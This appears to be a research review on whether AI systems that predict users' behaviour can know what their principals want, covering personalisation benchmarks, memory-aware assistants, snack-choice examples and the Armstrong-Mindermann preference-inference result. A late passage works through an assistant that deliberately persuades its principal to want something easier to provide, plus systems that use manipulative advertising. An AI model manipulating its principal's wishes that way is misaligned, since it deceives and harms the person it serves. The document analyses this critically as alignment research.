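Researchers often test personalisation by giving a model the wrong user's history and measuring how far accuracy falls. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) showed that this test can greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. The model had to choose one of 15 categories for a news article, using six earlier articles from the same user's history.

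| History available to the model | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched for category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, with a model trained to work without it | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None, with a model trained to use it | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

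A random user has usually read or written about other subjects, so that user's history can mislead the model. Six category labels, without any article text, reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random user's. Removing the history at test time can also exaggerate its value, if the model has learned to rely on it. The best estimate of what history adds is the 2.3-point lead of a model trained with it over one trained without it.

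The benefit was less certain for people the model had not encountered in training. Using their own history instead of a similar user's raised the score by only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gain was 3.2 points for people in the training data.

### What a user will do next

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) uses a benchmark called OmniBehavior to test how well models predict a user's actions. The benchmark is built from three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. It contains 2.12 million interactions, including video views, comments, purchases and customer service conversations. A model receives a user's profile and past behaviour, then predicts what that user did in a new situation.

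| Predictor | Overall | Actions on videos, such as likes | Watching time | Customer-service messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 56.1 | 50.2 | 68.8 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.6 | 33.1 | 64.2 | 57.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.5 | 26.9 | 64.4 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 66.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | 31.5 | 65.0 | 46.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 63.3 | 50.3 |

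The best model's overall score of 44.55 is an average of three kinds of measure, so it doesn't mean that the model was right 45% of the time. For actions such as likes, the measure is F1, which penalises both missed actions and false alarms. Users took such actions on only about 9% of videos, so always predicting an action would score about 16. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only slightly better. It also judged the customer-service messages, which may have favoured Claude models.

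The human annotators were strangers to the users. They searched through each user's records and completed only a sample of the tasks. Their score shows that the records contain information the models failed to use. A better predictor could beat that score, because the annotators had trouble finding and combining evidence scattered through long histories.

Models predicted a user's actions better when given that user's own history. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters ranked an action that happened above one that didn't 67% of the time with the user's history, 52% with no history and 49% with someone else's. Some of this benefit may come from learning how active each person is. Extending the input from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens to include more history did not steadily improve predictions.

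The models' errors tended to make users look alike. Models overestimated how often people would like, share or buy things, and simulated customers were polite even when the real ones were angry about a missing or broken item. Simulated users also differed much less from one another than real users did. Among real users, the typical difference between two periods of one person's behaviour was 0.29 times the difference between two people, compared with about 0.7 to 0.87 times among simulated users.

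*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model for each person. The data came from screenshots of a month of phone use by 20 people, which a vision-language model turned into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. A predictor had to forecast the next eight actions, about two minutes of use, from the previous 16.

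The system, LongNAP, first writes down what the user seems to be doing. It uses this note to search its earlier notes about the same person, revises its reasoning and then makes a prediction. During training, Gemini 3 Flash scored how closely each prediction resembled what the user did next, from 0 to 1, and reinforcement learning rewarded higher scores.

| Model | Recent actions only | With retrieved past actions | LongNAP, trained on the user |
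|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26 | 0.27 | – |

Looking up past behaviour barely helped either model, but training let the small one overtake Gemini. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same person's data scored only 0.21, so the training method also mattered. Because Gemini provided both the rewards and the final scores, LongNAP could have learned to make predictions that Gemini in particular scores highly. But two of the researchers also compared predictions by hand and usually preferred LongNAP's.

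LongNAP probably learned about both the task and the person. A version trained on ten people and tested on five others beat Gemini by 13%, compared with 39% for the personal versions. Testing one person's LongNAP on another person would show more directly how much it had learned about the individual.

Even the personal versions were usually wrong about what came next. Only 17% of their predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means getting the main activity right but missing some details. Among the most confident tenth of predictions, 26% scored that high. Average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46 depending on the person.

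### Assistants that remember the user

Many assistants now store information from earlier conversations, but users don't always like the answers that draw on it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair used memories about the person, and the other came from the same model without those memories.

With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer written with memories 39% of the time and the one written without them 42% of the time. When the researchers told models to use personal information whenever possible, these figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the results may not apply to everyday answers.

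Automatic judges overestimated how often people would prefer answers that used memories. On pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and a Skywork reward model 81%. GPT-5.2 matched people's choices 58% of the time, only slightly better than always choosing the answer without memories (55%).

The researchers then trained a simple model on 12 features of the answers, and it matched 72.8% of the choices. The two most influential features were how many more headings the answer with memories had and how much longer it was. Adding the features related to memory to the others raised accuracy by about 6 points. The researchers tested the model on people who were not in the training data, so it had learned how people generally want assistants to use memories rather than any one person's tastes.

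Three days later, ten participants judged some of the pairs again and repeated their strong preferences 74% of the time. If people's slips are random, the formula for annotator agreement gives a ceiling on accuracy of about 85%, so 72.8% is further from the limit than its closeness to 74% may suggest.

Even a rough description of a user can help predict which style of answer they will choose. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 800 pairs of answers from users of a Chinese AI assistant. They gave 19 AI judges a profile of each user with broad facts such as age group, region, education and how often the user gave feedback.

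| What made the user's chosen answer better | Average change in accuracy with the profile | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised the user's current state | −0.7 points | 6 of 19 |
| It identified an underlying need | −1.9 points | 6 of 19 |
| It suited the user's preferred style | +10.7 points | 19 of 19 |
| It respected a long-term preference | +1.7 points | 10 of 19 |

The best judge, which the researchers trained on users' reactions, improved from 76.9% to 81.9% overall, close to the human annotators' 82.7%. But using a profile to write a better answer was harder than using it to judge one. When seven assistants answered with and without the profile, this judge preferred the answers written without the profile 55% of the time, even when the judge could see the profile.

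An assistant also has to find the right memory and recognise when it applies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models. Systems that searched past interactions rarely supplied the relevant preference when the assistant needed it. Storing preferences in a file worked better, but assistants then applied them where they didn't fit.

### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask what the user wants. In the test by Ma and colleagues, giving Gemini the user's criteria raised its average accuracy from 75% to 98%. Asking would probably help less in practice, because real users may not be able to list everything they want.

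Asking a user a question helps more when the assistant is less certain what they want. Suppose 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one. An assistant that always gives a short answer is right 60% of the time, so asking could improve its accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. If 95% want a short answer, asking adds at most 5 points and may not be worth the interruption. *Is That Clear?* (2026) applies a similar rule in an experiment, using only questions about preferences that the user hasn't stated and that could change the recommendation.

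The best kind of question may change during a conversation. *When and How to Ask* (2026) surveyed 328 people, who mostly preferred questions about general features when someone's needs were still vague and questions about specific items once those needs were clearer. The survey did not measure how much the answers improved later predictions.

Some users have no settled preference. In a study for *Beyond expert users* (2026), people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, including neckline, material and price. The researchers separated the features each participant already had a settled preference about from the rest. *Beyond expert users* argues that assistants should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. If someone has never thought about necklines, more data about their past or a larger model may not reveal which one they want. Their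 choice may depend on which options the assistant shows them and how it describes them.

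## From predicting people to serving a particular person

An assistant that predicts its principal's choices may still not know what would help. This is a difficulty for the argument that capable AI systems will know what their principals want, which has four steps:

1. More capable models predict people better.
2. This also holds for the particular person or organisation that a system serves.
3. A system that can predict its principal has what it needs to act on the principal's wishes.
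4. The only remaining problem is therefore to motivate the system to do so.

Most of the evidence so far concerns the first step. The evidence on individuals concerns the second, where data about the person usually helped more than a better model. The third step needs the most scrutiny, because a model could get a perfect prediction score even if that step were false.

### The argument and its critics

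In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore defended an early version of this view. He argued that scenarios in which a highly intelligent AI does terrible harm despite being programmed to be friendly are logically incoherent, because the AI would notice the flaw itself.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes the more limited claim that GPT-4 comes close to being a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, because anyone can ask it about an outcome and usually get a sensible answer. Researchers had long worried about how to write down such a function. Barnett's standard is the judgment of an ordinary person, not a perfect moral theory. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, only that it can identify them in a form people can read and use.

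The post was aimed at researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people will approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting the right goal into the system's preferences. Rob Bensinger, whom Barnett quotes, adds that developers have to give a system its goals before it is clever enough to understand what they want, and that understanding this later gives it no reason to change its goals.

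Other commenters argued over whether a system could simply ask a language model what is good. A critic compared this to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers, which also gives access to human values but doesn't make a powerful system safe. A defender replied that a built-in language model, unlike a person on the phone, would have the same information as the system and keep up with it.

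Most of this dispute is about motivation, but Nate Soares of MIRI had also questioned the third step. In 2016 he wrote that human preferences are often contradictory, and that extracting them safely from a model of a human would be hard. Good motivation doesn't remove this difficulty, because an assistant can try its hardest to please someone and still buy apples when they wanted oranges.

### One snack, two explanations

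Ines buys a snack every afternoon and picks chocolate over fruit 70% of the time. She may simply like chocolate more. Or she may want to eat fruit and give in when she sees the chocolate. The sigmoid function from reward models can describe both cases:

P(chocolate) = sigmoid(liking + temptation)

Liking is how much more she values chocolate than fruit, and temptation is a pull towards chocolate that she would rather not feel.

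| | She likes chocolate more | She gives in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.85 | −1.00 |
| Temptation | 0 | 1.85 |
| Predicted share of chocolate | 70% | 70% |
| Useful help | Keep chocolate in stock | Order fruit ahead of time |

Both explanations give the same loss, which is the lowest possible without information about the particular day. Recording another thousand purchases would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

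A digital copy of Ines wouldn't solve the problem either. *Identity from the Outside* proposes judging such a copy by whether its responses match the distribution of the person's own, given their history and situation. A copy of Ines that bought chocolate on 70% of days would pass this test, but her assistant still wouldn't know what to order on a given day.

Having Ines order a week ahead, with no chocolate in sight, would help show whether she likes chocolate more or gives in to temptation. Temptation would fall to zero, so she would order chocolate 70% of the time if she likes it more, but only 27% of the time if she had been giving in. Dutch researchers ran a similar test with 585 people, according to Live Science's *Snacks Overpower Our Best Intentions*. About half said they would choose an apple or a banana. When the snacks arrived a week later, 27% of them took a candy bar or a waffle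 instead, while more than 90% of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack stuck with it. People mostly switched from healthy snacks to unhealthy ones, which fits temptation better than random changes of mind.

Psychologists often explain such reversals by hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay matters a lot if it is close but very little if it is far away. In a simple version, a person divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. In this example, chocolate is worth 6 to Ines immediately, and fruit is worth 10 a day later, when she feels better for having eaten it.

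| When she decides | Chocolate | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |
| A week before | 6/8 = 0.75 | 10/9 = 1.11 |

Someone orders fruit in advance but takes chocolate on the day, although the snacks haven't changed. If she discounted exponentially, with each day of delay reducing value by the same percentage, her ranking would never reverse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that no other form of discounting guarantees this consistency. It gives the example of a person who buys a gym membership intending to exercise.

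Ines's advance order may not show what she really wants, because advance orders have biases of their own. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked people to choose a snack for the following week and found that their hunger at the time affected the choice. Someone who has just eaten may order fruit because she can't imagine being hungry, and in that case the advance order is the mistake. To prefer one choice over the other, an assistant has to assume something about the conditions under which a person's choices reflect her real wishes.

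### Why behaviour doesn't fix preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They assume from the start that the observer can predict the person perfectly. A reward function R gives a score to every action in every situation, and a planner p is the process, including all its biases, that turns those scores into behaviour π:

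p(R) = π

The observer knows π exactly and wants to find R. Yet for every possible R, some p produces the same π. If Ines always buys chocolate, these explanations all fit:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Chocolate more than fruit | She takes what she values most |
| Fruit more than chocolate | She takes what she values least |
| Neither | She buys chocolate whatever she values |

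Each row predicts every purchase correctly. If nothing else narrows down the choice, any plan an assistant follows will fall short by at least half the worst possible amount under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. A program can build each explanation in the table from the behaviour with very little extra code. A realistic account is longer, because it has to specify when Ines is tempted and how strongly. It also has a mirror image of almost the same length, in which Ines wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and always fails to get it.

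It is certain that any reward function can fit, and the proof takes one line. The other claims are less firm. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex rests on informal arguments, and the results on simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

In practice, nobody believes that Ines is trying to avoid chocolate and failing every time. People regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" (beliefs about what counts as a plausible wish or a reasonable decision) that observation alone can't supply.

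Language models learn from text full of such judgments, so a model could predict what most people would say Ines wants, and a developer could tell an assistant to rely on that prediction. The result therefore doesn't rule out the third step, but it shows that predicting behaviour is not enough and that someone has to choose which assumptions the assistant uses. People's judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, so the choice will sometimes affect the answer.

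Two ordinary motives can also lead a rational person to the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to match his bet. She may want the money and calculate from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that he is ahead. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to tell these motives apart, although the observer would still rely on assumptions about how people behave.

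Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a similar puzzle the easy goal inference problem. An observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this easy version unsolved. He also expects ordinary progress in AI to bring fairly good predictions of human behaviour, so he accepts something close to the first step and asks what remains.

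He answers that a perfectly accurate model only lets a system imitate a person. To do better than the person, the system must distinguish the person's mistakes from the rest of their behaviour, and more accurate prediction doesn't make it able to do that. A simple model of errors works well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would for running a company or designing a city.

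Researchers have made some progress by assuming that people make a particular kind of mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) considers people who walk to lunch past a donut shop. Someone who doesn't foresee the temptation may set out for a vegetarian cafe but stop for a donut on the way, while someone who does may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The detour is hard to explain if the person simply prefers donuts, so it is good evidence of what they want, provided the model of temptation is right. A more ambitious approach, which Rohin Shah discussed in an interview with Filan (2020), is to learn people's mistakes and goals together. Researchers don't know exactly how people fall short of their goals, so they can't program the mistakes in.

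### Choices, statements and wishes on reflection

"What the principal wants" can mean what a person chooses, what they say they want, or what they would want after thinking it over. A model could predict one of these well and the others badly.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with what they said had mattered in making them. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of imaginary emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI help draft. Afterwards they ranked four features by how much each had mattered. Urgency ranked first on average (2.06), just ahead of the effort of writing the email (2.18). But how often people chose an email correlated with effort (0.60) and almost not at all with urgency.

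| Rule for predicting the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights from people's stated rankings | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 58.9% |
| Weights from people's choices | 61.3% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is about 27 of the 750 choices. The weights in the bottom row came from choices in the same study, which probably makes that rule look better than it is. Still, asking people what mattered to them gave no advantage over treating all four features as equally important.

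In this study, the researchers treat the choices as correct and the statements as mistaken. An assistant that helps Ines avoid chocolate treats her statement as correct and her choices as mistaken. Both can be reasonable, so a rule such as "trust what people do" will fail in some cases. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of an online platform that follows this rule. In the model, users sometimes spend long sessions on the platform and get very little from them. Some changes to the content raise engagement while making users less happy, until they abruptly quit. A platform that predicted clicks perfectly could keep making such changes.

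*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns systems with a duty to act in someone's interests, suggests that an adviser's job could include correcting a person's inconsistencies. To do that, the adviser needs some idea of what the person would want on reflection, which is hard to determine. Armstrong and Mindermann recount a study in which psychologists argued for one answer to a puzzle about risk, and some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational. What someone would want on reflection may therefore depend on which arguments they hear.

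The studies of reward models and digital twins treat choices or survey answers as the correct result, so their scores don't measure what people would want on reflection. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most also relied heavily on preferences and didn't define values, which risks reducing values to binary choices. Researchers could get closer to measuring reflective wishes by asking people a month later which of their choices they were glad they had made, and testing whether models can predict the answers. These answers would still be self-reports, but people would give them with more experience.

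### New decisions, influence and organisations

The two explanations of Ines's snacks make the same prediction only while her circumstances stay the same. A model with the wrong explanation could be accurate for years and then fail when she starts ordering in advance. Larger decisions may have no close precedent, as when a founder first considers selling their company. Digital twins already predict people much less accurately on unfamiliar subjects, and a capable assistant might propose options that nobody has had to judge before.

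An assistant can also change the person it is predicting. If it stocked Ines's office with only chocolate, she might eat chocolate on 95% of days, and its best possible accuracy would rise from 70% to 95% even though it had no more information about her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

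They also show that a system trying to satisfy someone could have a reason to do this deliberately. Suppose the assistant can satisfy Ines's present wishes to a value of 10. It could instead persuade her to want something that is easy to provide. If the new wish counts as genuinely hers, satisfying it is worth 50. If not, the result is worth 9 by her original standards. Even with only a 5% chance that the new wish counts, the expected value of persuading her is

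0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 9 = 11.05

which is more than 10. The system would need some way of ruling out wishes that it had created itself, and a better forecast of how she will respond to persuasion wouldn't provide one.

An assistant's own records can cause a similar problem. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers personal archives that mix what someone wrote with a model's interpretations of it. If five summaries repeat one guess by the assistant, a system that loses track of where they came from could count them as five separate pieces of evidence about the person.

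When the principal is an organisation, there may be no single set of wishes to find. Take a company with three directors, who rank three uses for its profits:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Expand | Save | Pay dividends |
| Director B | Save | Pay dividends | Expand |
| Director C | Pay dividends | Expand | Save |

Two of the three directors prefer expanding to saving, two prefer saving to paying dividends, and two prefer paying dividends to expanding. Whichever option the company picks, a majority would rather have another, and a standard reward model can't represent this kind of loop. Even if a model predicted every director's vote perfectly, the outcome would still depend on the order of the votes. If the directors first choose between expanding and saving, then compare the winner with dividends, they pay dividends. If they first choose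 between saving and dividends, then compare the winner with expanding, they expand.

Organisations settle such conflicts with rules about who may decide what, so an assistant also has to check whether anyone with authority has made the decision. In Alpay and Alpay's system for individuals, the owner consents only by giving a separate instruction, so a diary entry such as "I should agree" doesn't count. Likewise, a company hasn't agreed to a purchase just because a manager sent an enthusiastic email or a forecast gives a 95% chance that the board will approve it.

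### Asking, avoiding serious errors and hidden knowledge

Supporters of the argument can reply that an assistant doesn't have to infer everything from behaviour, because it can ask. Asking Ines "Shall I order fruit for next week?" could reveal more about her than another year of purchases. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tests a more systematic version. A model infers preferences from a person's choices and puts the three most important into words. The person then confirms or removes each one. This lets people correct the model's explanation of their choices as well as its predictions.

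Asking works only if people know what they want and can say it, and the email study suggests that they sometimes can't. Their answers also mustn't depend too much on mood, hunger or the wording of the question, and the assistant has to recognise when to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies in theory, because answers are behaviour too, and Christiano's table would already contain them. But in practice we need to assume only that people's considered answers usually reflect their wishes. Most people would accept this, so the reply is strong for everyday tasks. It is weaker when people have no settled preference, or when the assistant has already shaped what they think.

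Another reply is that an assistant doesn't need to predict every choice as long as it avoids serious errors. Emptying someone's savings account does far more harm than buying them the wrong snack, and a model can distinguish these errors without much information about the person. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that systems which follow instructions safely can tolerate many more errors than systems that pursue long-term goals as hard as they can.

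This reply requires the assistant to recognise serious errors before it makes them, and average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can. An assistant might consider 10,000 actions in a year, ten of which would do serious damage.

| Model | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions queried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Checks when in doubt | 9 of 10 | 100 | 99.0% |

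The more accurate model is much more dangerous. Some serious errors also depend on facts about one person. Sharing someone's new address with their brother is usually harmless, but it could be disastrous if they moved to get away from him. As with reward models, the assistant must not search too hard for the action with the highest predicted approval.

Finally, prediction tests may understate what models have learned about people. GPT-4 did badly on questions about faux pas until researchers changed how they asked, and many post-trained models forecast better when they state percentages. A model might likewise have learned a good deal about why Ines buys chocolate, even though its forecast gives only the 70%. To support the third step, this knowledge would have to be about the principal in particular, separate wishes from mistakes, and guide what the assistant does. Researchers could check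 for it by asking a model what Ines would choose if she ordered a week ahead and which purchases she would regret, then comparing its answers with hers.
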